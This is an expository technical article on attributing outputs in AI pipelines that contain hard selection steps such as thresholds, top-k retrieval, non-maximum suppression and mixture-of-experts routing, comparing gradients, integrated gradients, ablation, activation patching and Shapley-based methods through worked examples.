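# Attributing behavior in AI pipelines with hard selection steps

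## Selection steps and the main attribution methods

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which the output of one component is the input of the next. Attribution means assigning an output, or a change in an output, to the inputs, components or earlier steps behind it. For example, an engineer may want to know why a camera system missed a pedestrian, or an auditor may want to know which document lay behind a wrong answer. Researchers developed many of the standard attribution methods for single neural networks, whose outputs mostly change smoothly when their inputs change. Pipelines usually also contain selection steps, which keep some candidates and discard the rest, and the output of a selection step changes abruptly. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a language-model pipeline that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, lists models, rules, retrievers, language-model judges and gates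 among the components of such systems. The last step of the audited pipeline is also a selection, from four possible dispositions.

### Three pipelines and where they select

An object detector takes a photograph of a street and proposes many boxes, each with coordinates and a confidence score. A threshold drops every box that scores below, say, 0.5. Several surviving boxes usually surround the same car, so the detector then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes boxes that overlap it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the shared area of two boxes divided by their combined area.

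In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question with retrieved documents placed in its input. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened. The retriever scores every document in a collection against the query and passes only the k highest-scoring ones to the model, which is called top-k retrieval. Suppose k is 2. Document A scores 0.82 and gives the year 1932. Document B scores 0.79 and describes the architect, with no date. Document C scores 0.64 and also gives 1932. The language model reads A and B and writes "1932". Generating text also involves selection, because the system picks one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) describes text generation as a series of one-of-K choices, where K is the size of the vocabulary.

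A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside an agent scaffold, a program that executes the model's tool calls and returns the results to it. An agent asked to move a meeting might search a calendar, read the result and then send an email. For each call, the model chooses a tool and its arguments. The record of these actions and observations is the agent's trajectory. A different call at one step can change everything after it.

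### Selection steps as functions

A threshold at level τ turns a score s into a keep-or-drop value:

h(s) = 1 if s ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The derivative of h is the limit of (h(s + ε) − h(s)) / ε as ε shrinks to zero. If s is not equal to τ, a small enough ε leaves the score on the same side of the threshold, so the numerator is 0 and the derivative is 0. At s = τ, a downward step of size ε changes h by 1, and the ratio 1/ε grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no derivative exists. The derivative is therefore zero "almost everywhere", which means everywhere except on a set of points with zero total length, in this case the single point τ.

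Gomez, Wang and Tang (2026), in *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections*, write top-k selection in nearly the same form. Candidate i gets the value

rᵢ(x) = 1 if xᵢ ≥ Tₖ(x), and 0 otherwise,

where Tₖ(x) is the k-th largest of all the scores. Top-k is therefore a threshold whose level depends on the competition. In the bridge example the level is 0.79. Document C can climb from 0.64 to 0.78 without any effect, and at 0.80 it displaces B, whose own score never moved. Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming*, state the general result: the operator is piecewise constant, and its Jacobian, the table of all its partial derivatives, is either zero or undefined.

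NMS assigns box i the value 0 if a higher-scoring box that has already been kept overlaps it by more than a set IoU threshold, and 1 otherwise. The IoU varies continuously as a box moves, but NMS only checks whether it exceeds the threshold, so the same boxes survive as long as no score or overlap comparison changes. The derivative of these values is therefore zero except where two scores tie or an overlap equals the threshold.

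A language model that always takes the likeliest token applies an argmax, the operation that returns the position of the largest entry. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents argmax as a generalisation of the greater-than comparison, so the reasoning about thresholds carries over. Random sampling looks different, because the same probabilities can yield different tokens. A device called the Gumbel-max trick separates the chance from the rest:

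chosen token = argmax over j of (log pⱼ + gⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability of token j and the gⱼ are independent random numbers from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. Once the noise has a value, the choice is an ordinary function of the probabilities. It stays on one token until the sum for another token overtakes it, and then it jumps. The probability of a given token still changes smoothly, so its gradient exists; the draw has no useful one. The same holds for a sampled tool call.

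*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) uses this construction to work out what would have happened under other conditions with the same random noise, and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to text. With the noise fixed, the outcome can change only if some alternative becomes more likely relative to the token originally drawn. The 2019 paper notes that data alone cannot distinguish this mechanism from any other that yields the same probabilities. Any claim about which token "the same draw" would have produced therefore depends partly on a modelling choice.

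A zero derivative matters because training software computes gradients by multiplying derivatives along the chain of operations. If a query x determines a score g(x), the score determines a selection h, and the selection determines an output f, then the derivative of the output with respect to the query contains the factor h′, which is 0, so the product is 0 however much the query matters. Gradients still reach the selected content. For example, the probability of "1932" has non-zero gradients with respect to the words of document A, but a zero gradient with respect to the retrieval score that selected A. An analyst can easily mistake this partial attribution for a complete one.

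### Four families of attribution method

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in each input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that this can fail even in a continuous network. Its example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so the method gives x no credit, even though x is the only input.

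Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the actual input x with a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, i numbers the input features and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the ReLU example the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change. This is an instance of completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the difference in output:

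Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The method needs between 20 and 300 calls to the network. The proof of completeness assumes that F is continuous. If a selection step on the path makes the output jump, the sum can leave out that change.

Ablation removes or blanks a part and measures how the output changes. It requires no derivatives, so it works on any system that can be run twice, but the analyst must choose what replaces the part. In neural networks, analysts commonly set an activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, relays a warning that if the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, a state that no input ever produces. *Who Makes the Decision?* fixes a "null policy" for each component in advance, which is the output that the rest of the pipeline receives once the component is removed.

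Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this with factual recall in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The analyst runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation, such as a layer's output, replaced by the saved value. If the model's prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for each layer shows which layers carry that information. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching preserves information about the language and sentence form, which blanking the activation would also disturb.

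Patching activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If a component works when either A or B supplies its signal, noising only one of them has no effect because the other still supplies the signal, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. If the component needs both A and B, noising either one disrupts the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it.

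A component's measured effect may also change when another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether a component with an effect of +0.5 would keep that effect after a change upstream. They tested this on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The circuit completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Changing an upstream component altered the effect of a downstream one by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for that one link in that circuit, but they call the result exploratory.

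Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought them into wide use for explaining individual predictions through a framework called SHAP. The Shapley value of a part is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the parts can be added:

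φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of n parts, S runs over the groups that lack part i, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two parts can be added in two orders. Suppose a language model gives the right answer with probability 0.1 with neither of two documents, 0.6 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 0.9 with both. The first document adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The second adds 0.2 or 0.3, which averages to 0.25. The two values sum to 0.8, the gain from having both documents. Ablation from the full set gives 0.6 and 0.3, which sum to 0.9, more than that gain.

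Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, restate the theorem that justifies Shapley values, which is that they are the only division satisfying a short list of axioms, including that the shares sum to the total and that a part with no influence gets nothing. They also show that this uniqueness holds only once v is given. A model does not come with a v, so someone has to define its output when a feature is "absent", and different definitions yield different Shapley values. A common definition sets absent features to their baseline values. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, argue that the resulting mixtures of real and baseline values often lie far from any of the model's training data.

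Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a trivial function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁, the smaller input, which determines the minimum. The Shapley approach attributes half to each input. They consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

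### Selection held fixed or re-run

With any of the four families, an analyst studying a pipeline must also choose whether to keep the original candidates after a change or rerun the selection step. This choice often matters more than the choice of method. If the model in the bridge example answers "1932" whenever at least one document in its input gives that year, and otherwise fails, the two computations give the following results.

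| | Selection held fixed | Selection re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Delete document A | Model reads B alone and fails | Model reads B and C and answers "1932" |
| Delete document C | No change | No change |
| Shapley values of A, B, C | 1, 0, 0 | ½, 0, ½ |

When the selection is re-run, document C gets half the credit, even though the model never read it. The arithmetic is correct, because C would have supplied the answer if A were missing, and the two documents contribute equally over all orderings. But the second column is plainly wrong as an account of which text the model used.

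The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this distinction its standard causal form. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the total effect of a change as what happens when everything downstream responds to it, and a direct effect as what happens when the intermediate variables stay put. Write Y for the output, x* for the original input, x for the changed one, and Z(x) for the selection that input x leads to. Then

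total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)).

Re-running the selection gives the total effect, while holding it fixed at the original choice gives the natural direct effect. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a failure as 0, deleting document A has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0. The new selection contributes the difference of +1.

Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, in which the analyst holds the intermediate variable at a chosen value. The effect can depend on that value. In one of his examples, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its pre-treatment level of zero, but it works if aspirin is held at a normal dose. Similarly, rewording a query may help a language model only in combination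 with a document that the old wording failed to retrieve. "Selection held fixed" must therefore specify which selection, and here it means the original one unless the text says otherwise.

Whether to measure the direct or total effect depends on the purpose. Pearl notes that a court hearing a discrimination case wants the direct effect of an applicant's sex on the hiring decision, with qualifications unchanged, while a health authority wants the total effect of a drug on the population under existing habits. The owner of a document collection who is considering deleting A needs to re-run the retriever, since it will choose again after the deletion. A developer checking whether the language model relied on A for this answer needs to keep the original selection fixed. Neither computation can replace the other, and running both takes little compute in a system this small.

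An analyst patching inside a network faces the same choice. After changing one site, the analyst can either let a later site recompute or clamp it at its clean value. Kadu and colleagues liken the first option to a total effect and the second to a controlled direct effect. They prove that, for an idealised linear link between the sites, each design can distinguish some pairs of mechanisms that the other cannot.

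*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measures the difference in a real model, OLMoE-1B-7B. This model is a mixture of experts: inside its layers, a router scores a set of sub-networks for each token and sends the token to the top few, so routing is a top-k selection step within a single network. Nguyen computed integrated gradients on 60 questions, once with the routing recomputed at every point on the path from the baseline and once with it fixed to the routing for the real input. The measure was the completeness residual, the gap between the summed attributions and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change.

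When routing was recomputed, the median residual was 56% at 20 integration steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200, so adding steps did not steadily reduce it. When routing was frozen, the median residual fell smoothly from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. At 200 steps, freezing the routing gave the lower residual on 57 of the 60 questions. Pilots on two other mixture-of-experts models showed the same qualitative pattern.

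The frozen version's low residual shows only that the sums come closer to balancing when routing is held fixed, not that this version is the right one. Despite their poor residual, the recomputed attributions still ranked tokens usefully. When Nguyen deleted tokens in the order of their scores, the ranking beat random orderings on 91% of the targets.

Generated text raises the issue again, since every token the model has written is a past selection that now serves as input. In Nguyen's tests on 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution for the next token, against 25% for the user's question. Anyone who uses these scores to judge how the prompt shaped the answer will underestimate its influence. Nguyen recommends keeping the written tokens in place but distributing all the attribution over the prompt, which changed about half of the five top-ranked prompt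 tokens. Changing the prompt and letting the model write a new answer is also a legitimate experiment, but it measures something else.

### Pre-emption

In what philosophers call pre-emption, one cause produces an effect while a second stands ready to produce it if the first does not. For example, if a play's lead actor had fallen ill, the understudy would have gone on, but the lead who did perform still contributed to that evening's performance. The simple test of causation, which is to remove the suspected cause and check whether the effect disappears, fails in such cases. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) contains a minimal case, a diagram of three idealised neurons in which one makes another fire. If the first is switched off, a backup makes the target fire anyway, so the output is unchanged.

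Selection steps produce pre-emption by design. A top-k retriever fills k places as long as the collection holds enough documents, so deleting a selected document promotes the runner-up. If the highest-scoring box is removed before NMS runs, a box that NMS would have deleted can survive, often around the same car. An agent that loses access to one search tool may find the same fact with another. If the replacement leads to the same output, ablating the original candidate and re-running the selection gives an effect of zero even though that candidate produced the original output, as happens with document A.

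Neural networks show a milder form. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", components that become active when an analyst disables the ones that normally do a task. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% for ablation to detect. Mueller writes that in cases of pre-emption, simple ablation would find the original cause and miss the backup. This is true when the backup compensates only partly, as in that study, but ablation misses both when a runner-up replaces the original completely.

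Holding the selection fixed prevents the runner-up from replacing a deleted document, which removes this source of false zeros. It does not help with overdetermination, in which two sufficient causes operate at the same time. If the retriever had passed both A and C to the model, deleting either one would have left "1932" in the input, whether or not the retriever ran again. Shapley values would give each document one half, because they also count the orderings in which that document is added before the other.

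Mueller suggests finding hidden backups by ablating the components already found and then looking for new ones that have begun to matter, and finding simultaneous causes by searching over sets of components. In the bridge example, deleting A and then C makes the answer disappear. The number of runs rises quickly with the size of the collection, and testing every pair among 1,000 documents takes 499,500 runs.

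## Thresholds and chains of models

Integrated gradients fails even on a score threshold, the simplest selection step. Suppose a system outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5, and 0 otherwise. The baseline input is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 1), so the output changes by 1. The straight path between them runs through the points (α, α) and crosses the threshold at α = 0.75. The gradient is zero everywhere on the path except at that single point, which adds nothing to the integral, so both inputs receive an attribution of 0. More integration steps do not help, because the gradient is zero at the added points too.

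Integrated gradients can handle a function that levels off, as in the earlier ReLU example, because the gradient is non-zero elsewhere on the path. By contrast, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), which is flat around (0, 0), so integrating along a path that stays in the flat region assigns zero to both inputs. These attributions correctly sum to the change in output, which is also zero. If a path crosses a hard threshold, the gradient is still zero on both sides but the output changes, so the attributions miss the entire change.

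One way to apply integrated gradients to a step is to replace the step with a steep ramp and let the ramp grow steeper. Merrill and colleagues point out that many sequences of continuous functions approach the same step, and that they can lead to different attributions. If the ramp depends only on x₁ + x₂, its two partial derivatives are equal, so each input receives ½ at any steepness. But a ramp could also rise only in the x₁ direction within an ever smaller neighbourhood of the crossing point, which would approach the same step and give x₁ all the credit. With more than one variable, a method therefore needs a rule for dividing each jump.

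### Dividing the credit at each jump

Merrill and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2019, in Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG). They worked at ZestFinance, a company that built lending models, and American lenders have to explain individual credit decisions. Many lending models use decision trees, which compare one variable at a time with a threshold and output a constant for each combination of answers. Some combine trees with neural networks, so the output changes smoothly in places and jumps in others. GIG handles both kinds of change:

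1. Collect the thresholds from all the trees and find every point at which the straight path from baseline to input crosses one.
2. Split the function along the path into a continuous part and a part that changes only at the jumps.
3. Apply ordinary integrated gradients to the continuous part.
4. At each jump, give the whole change to the variable whose threshold the path crosses. If the path crosses the thresholds of several variables at the same point, divide the change by Shapley values, using the outputs in the regions that meet there.
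5. Add up the results.

If k variables cross at once, 2ᵏ regions meet, so the Shapley split could require a lot of computation. But in the models that Merrill and colleagues studied, at most a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one variable. Ward and colleagues describe a fast way to find the crossings in a tree. The algorithm follows both ends of the path down the tree and cuts the path in two wherever the ends take different branches.

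Suppose the output is 1 when x₁ is at least 0.3 and x₂ is at least 0.6, with the same baseline and input as before. At α = 0.3 the path crosses the threshold for x₁, but the output stays at 0 because x₂ is also only 0.3. At α = 0.6 the path crosses the threshold for x₂ and the output jumps to 1, so GIG gives all the credit to x₂. Shapley values computed from the same baseline give each variable half, because whichever is changed second completes the condition. The methods differ because GIG uses only the function's values near the path, a restriction that Merrill and colleagues adopt as an axiom. The Shapley calculation also uses the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are far from the path.

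GIG's attributions depend on how each variable is scaled. Suppose the system stores the cube of x₂ and compares it with 0.6³ = 0.216. It accepts the same cases, but the straight path now reaches the second threshold at α = 0.216, before the first at 0.3, so all the credit moves to x₁. Ward and colleagues note that, in general, nonlinear rescaling of a variable can alter attributions along a straight path but leaves Shapley values of this kind unchanged. They average GIG over many baseline inputs, which in many situations brings it closer to the Shapley values.

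Merrill and colleagues prove that GIG is the only method that satisfies their axioms. Ward and two co-authors, all of whom also worked on the 2019 paper, later wrote that such uniqueness claims are irrelevant to most machine-learning applications. They think the choice of path explains the differences in results more clearly than the axioms, which differ slightly from method to method.

In a more recent approach, *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) first choose attributions for functions that jump from 0 outside a box to 1 inside it, then build other models from these functions. In one of their definitions for two variables, a variable that lies within its side of the box gets a score equal to the length of the other side. If both variables range from 0 to 1, the box in the example has sides of 0.7 and 0.4, so x₁ scores 0.4 and x₂ scores 0.7. The second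 variable scores higher because its condition is harder to meet. The scores add up to 1.1 instead of 1, which the framework allows because they consider completeness too restrictive. Their general theory covers only continuous models, so it does not yet offer a finished method for thresholds.

| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 |
| GIG | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |
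| Box score of Taimeskhanov and Garreau | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Only the first row is plainly wrong. The others reflect different choices about which hypothetical inputs should count. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these attribution methods, likewise traces many of their apparent failures to the choice of baseline, path or value function.

### Boundaries that GIG does not cover

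The proof behind GIG requires every jump to occur where a single variable crosses a fixed value. Tree models meet this condition. So does an accept-or-reject cut-off on the combined score of many trees, because that score is constant within box-shaped regions. The opening example does not meet it, because the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 is diagonal. A cut-off on a neural network's score usually has a slanted or curved boundary in the space of raw inputs, so GIG does not cover that either. Merrill and colleagues suggest informally that credit could follow the direction perpendicular to a smooth boundary, but state that their proof does not extend to such cases.

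Their experiments also explain only scores, not a final cut-off. In one, they trained tree models to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and added a third variable. GIG gave this variable no credit when it was pure noise, some when it was half noise and half the correct answer, and all of it when it was a copy of the answer. This is a useful check that the method works on trees.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) avoids the restriction on boundaries with a method called Reveal-IG, which replaces each point on the path with a distribution of inputs and attributes changes in the average output. For a threshold, the average is the share of inputs that pass, which can change gradually even though each output is 0 or 1. For tabular data, the path starts from each variable's distribution in the dataset and gradually puts more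 weight on values near the actual one. The method differentiates only these weights, so it needs no gradient from the model. The image version does pass gradients through the model, so it would again return zeros on a hard threshold.

Reveal-IG's attributions sum to the change in the average output, which can differ from the change in the decision. The path ends at a narrow distribution around the input, so if the input is just above a cut-off, part of that distribution falls below the cut-off. If 30% of inputs pass at the start of the path and 80% pass at the end, the attributions sum to 0.5, even though the system accepted the actual input.

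Murphy and Shrestha say that the tabular version of Reveal-IG can explain tree models such as XGBoost, but their tabular benchmarks used small neural networks that predict continuous quantities. On California house prices, its attributions were more stable under small changes to the input, with an instability score of 6.8, against 8.6 for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and 13.9 for integrated gradients. On a test of whether the signs of the attributions predicted how the output would move, Reveal-IG scored 2.18, slightly below integrated gradients at 2.23 and KernelSHAP at 2.35. It was also much slower, taking about 1.5 seconds per explanation on a bike-rental dataset, against 1 to 3 milliseconds for the usual methods.

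### Passing credit back through a chain

Another option is to treat the threshold as a separate stage whose only input is the score. The score then receives all the credit for the jump, and that credit still has to be divided among the inputs that produced the score. The same problem arises whenever one model's output feeds another. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) addresses it with G-DeepSHAP, which explains each model with a technique suited to its type and then works backwards through the chain.

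Suppose an earlier model produces an intermediate value s, which a later model uses. The generalized rescale rule assigns credit to input i of the earlier model as follows:

credit to i = (contribution of i to the change in s) × (credit to s) / (change in s)

All changes are relative to the baseline input. If the earlier model has several outputs, the rule adds the results, and an output that did not change contributes nothing. Suppose an applicant's credit score is 0.5 above the baseline applicant's, and 0.1 of the change in a bank model's output is attributed to that score. Each unit of the score difference then receives 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 of attribution. If payment history accounts for 0.4 of the score difference and account age for the other 0.1, their attributions are 0.08 and 0.02.

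The rule resembles the chain rule of calculus but uses the ratio of two finite changes in place of a derivative, so it gives a non-zero answer across a jump. Chen and colleagues prove that the attributions add up to the full change in output at every stage. They also show that the results are exact Shapley values if every model in the chain is linear. For other chains, they accept approximate results with some bias in exchange for speed.

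They average over many baselines because a single one can distort the result. In an image classifier, an all-black baseline gave black pixels little credit even where they seemed important, while a random set of 1,000 training images gave more sensible attributions.

G-DeepSHAP can also work when different institutions own the models. For example, a bank may use a fraud score and a credit score from companies that will not disclose their models. The bank computes each score's attribution and sends it to the company that produced the score. That company divides the attribution among its own input variables and returns the result. The institutions have to cooperate and use the same baselines, but none has to disclose its model.

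Chen and colleagues simulated this arrangement with data on home-equity credit lines. Tree models produced the fraud score and the bank's final prediction, and a neural network produced the credit score. The whole chain was a modest predictor, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.681, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants using 100 baselines. Then, of the 22 variables, they replaced the values of the five with the largest positive or negative attributions and measured how the output changed. G-DeepSHAP was competitive with KernelSHAP and IME, another sampling method, and several orders of magnitude faster. It clearly outperformed LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, and ran about ten times faster. It also assigned attributions to variables hidden behind the two scores, such as the time since an applicant's last missed payment.

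In a second experiment, a neural network extracted features from handwritten digits, and a tree model used them to recognise zeros with 99.8% accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested each method's ranking of the pixels by removing the top 10%. G-DeepSHAP's ranking did better than KernelSHAP's and LIME's and about as well as IME's, and it took roughly a tenth of the computing time or less.

A third experiment treated the prediction error as the last stage of the chain. The researchers changed body weights from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data for a mortality model. Attributions of the error revealed the unit change for people who had died, but did not clearly reveal it for people who had survived, because a higher weight made the model more confident in its correct prediction.

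These results support the method for chains that pass numerical scores from one model to the next, but none of the three experiments ends with a hard decision. A tree-specific Shapley method handles the jumps inside tree models before the rescale rule applies.

Some recent work on composed systems avoids hard decisions. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) computes Shapley-based attributions for a model that sets portfolio weights, then uses derivatives to propagate them to measures of portfolio performance. This requires every later step to be differentiable. If the system bought only the ten highest-ranked stocks, the derivative through that choice would be zero.

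Replacing parts and running the system again has no such requirement. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies this approach to the component models of a bank's loss forecasts, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies it to the forecasts' inputs. Banks conventionally replace the old versions one at a time and record each change in the forecast. These changes add up exactly to the total difference, but each part's credit depends on the order of replacement. In the earlier example with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, whichever input is changed second gets all the credit. Both papers use Shapley values to average over the orders. An exact calculation needs a run for every combination of old and new parts, so ten parts require 1,024 runs.

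### A cut-off at the end of the chain

When a chain ends in a decision, the rescale rule can give credit to an input that has no effect on that decision. Suppose three inputs contribute 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 to a score of 1.7, the baseline score is 0, and the system accepts scores of at least 1.5. The decision changes by 1 and the score by 1.7, so the rule multiplies each contribution by 1/1.7, giving the inputs about 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. The first two inputs reach 1.6 without the third, and neither reaches 1.5 without the other, even with the third added, so the third input can never affect this decision. The exact Shapley values are ½, ½ and 0.

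Moving the cut-off makes the difference clearer:

| Cut-off | Rescale rule | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.06 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.06 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1.65 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.06 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

With one baseline, the rescaled values are the same wherever the cut-off lies between the baseline score and the actual one. They show how much each input contributed to the score, but little about which inputs the decision depended on. At a cut-off of 1.65, removing the third input would reverse the decision, yet that input gets only 6% of the credit. Averaging over many baselines makes the values depend partly on the cut-off, because a baseline that already passes gives no change in the decision and so no credit. For each remaining baseline, the way credit is divided among the inputs still doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies.

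Contributions that nearly cancel cause a worse problem. If two inputs contribute 3.0 and −2.9, the score is 0.1, which is enough for the system to accept if the cut-off is 0.05. The decision changes by 1, so the rescale rule multiplies each contribution by 1/0.1 = 10 and returns 30 and −29. The exact Shapley values are 1 and 0.

Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for three inputs, which have only eight combinations to check, but 30 inputs have about a billion. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard it is to explain scores and decisions. It shows that, for the numerical output of an ensemble of decision trees, an algorithm can compute Shapley values relative to a baseline in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an ensemble that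 decides by majority vote, the same task is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

Their proof uses the trees to encode a logic puzzle, a list of m clauses that must all be true at once. For each clause, they build a tree that votes 1 only if the clause is true and an extra input is switched on. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote 0, so a majority requires every clause tree to vote 1. The extra input has a positive Shapley value exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is a standard NP-hard problem.

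A threshold on a sum causes similar difficulty. Game theorists call this a weighted majority game, in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. The example above is such a game, with votes of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 and a quota of 1.5. The third player is a "dummy", whose votes never change the result. Identifying dummies is known to be co-NP-complete, and Marzouk and colleagues use this result to again rule out a polynomial-time method unless P = NP. These results concern the worst case, and many systems are easier. Sampling can estimate the values in large systems, but a sampled value of zero does not prove that an input is irrelevant, because the sample may have missed the few combinations in which it matters.

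*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives an exact algorithm for voting trees that checks every combination of one path from each tree. This is practical for a handful of trees, but ten trees with 32 paths each already produce about 10¹⁵ combinations.

### Explaining the score or the decision

Explaining the score instead of the decision avoids much of this difficulty. A score usually changes gradually, so gradient methods work on it, and fast Shapley algorithms exist for the scores of tree models. Score attributions are also informative for cases far from the cut-off, where no small change could alter the decision. However, they don't show whether an input changed what the system did.

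Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show how far apart the two answers can be. Their example has three inputs, each equal to 1, with 0 as the baseline value. The score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ = 22,

and the system acts if the score is at least 1. The Shapley values for the score are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ appears most important. Yet A₃ raises the score only when A₁ or A₂ is already present, and either of those is enough for the system to act. The Shapley values for the decision are ½, ½ and 0.

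Analysts can also explain the margin, the score minus the cut-off. (Merrill and colleagues use "margin" for a model's raw output.) Subtracting a fixed cut-off does not change any attribution, because the constant disappears when the method takes differences or derivatives. But comparing the attributions with the margin can show which inputs would reverse the decision if removed. In the example with contributions of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, the score of 1.7 exceeds the cut-off of 1.5 by 0.2. Removing either of the first two inputs would reverse the decision, because each contributes more than 0.2, while removing the third would not.

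This shortcut works when the score is a plain sum, but it can fail otherwise. In the example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the margin is 21 and the attributions of A₁ and A₂ add up to only 12, yet removing both brings the score to 0 and reverses the decision.

The cut-off can also depend on other candidates' scores, as in top-k retrieval. The margin is then the difference between a document's score and a competing document's score, and its attributions can differ from those of the score itself. For example, a query word that raises both documents' scores by 0.05 contributes to each score but not to the margin.

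Score attributions can also depend on whether an analyst expresses the score as log-odds, a probability or a rank among all applicants. The decisions stay the same as long as the analyst converts the cut-off to the same scale. When Merrill and colleagues converted the raw outputs of a neural network trained on forest data to approximate ranks, vertical distance to water rose from the ninth most important variable to the fifth. Shapley values for the decision do not depend on the scale, because the decision is the same function of the inputs on every scale. Lenders who approve a fixed percentage of applications have a reason to prefer ranks, since their cut-off is a position in the ranking.

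Even correct attributions for a decision don't show which inputs would have to be removed to reverse it, which the person affected may want to know. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare their first example with a system that acts only when A₁ and A₂ are both present. The Shapley values for the decision are again ½, ½ and 0, but reversing the decision requires removing both A₁ and A₂ in the first system and either one in the second.

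They therefore recommend listing the smallest sets of inputs whose removal reverses the decision. The first system has one such set, {A₁, A₂}, and the second has two, {A₁} and {A₂}. For one refused loan application, their method found three such sets: the loan size, the applicant's income, and two credit scores taken together. Replacing any one of these sets with average values would have led to approval.

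The score still helps to find these sets. The search starts with the changes that lower the score most and adds more inputs until the decision flips. By default it stops after 30 rounds, so it can miss some explanations. The results also depend on the replacement values. Average values may suit a manager reviewing a refusal, but for an applicant who wants to know what to change, Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest values typical of similar people whose applications succeeded.

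## Replacing a hard choice with a smooth one

Another way to attribute behavior across a selection step is to replace the step with a smooth function and compute that function's gradients. Engineers built most of these substitutes for training, where a gradient only has to improve the system overall and a developer can check the result by running the trained system with hard selection restored. A gradient used as an explanation describes the substitute, which may behave differently from the deployed system, and there is no similar check unless the analyst adds one.

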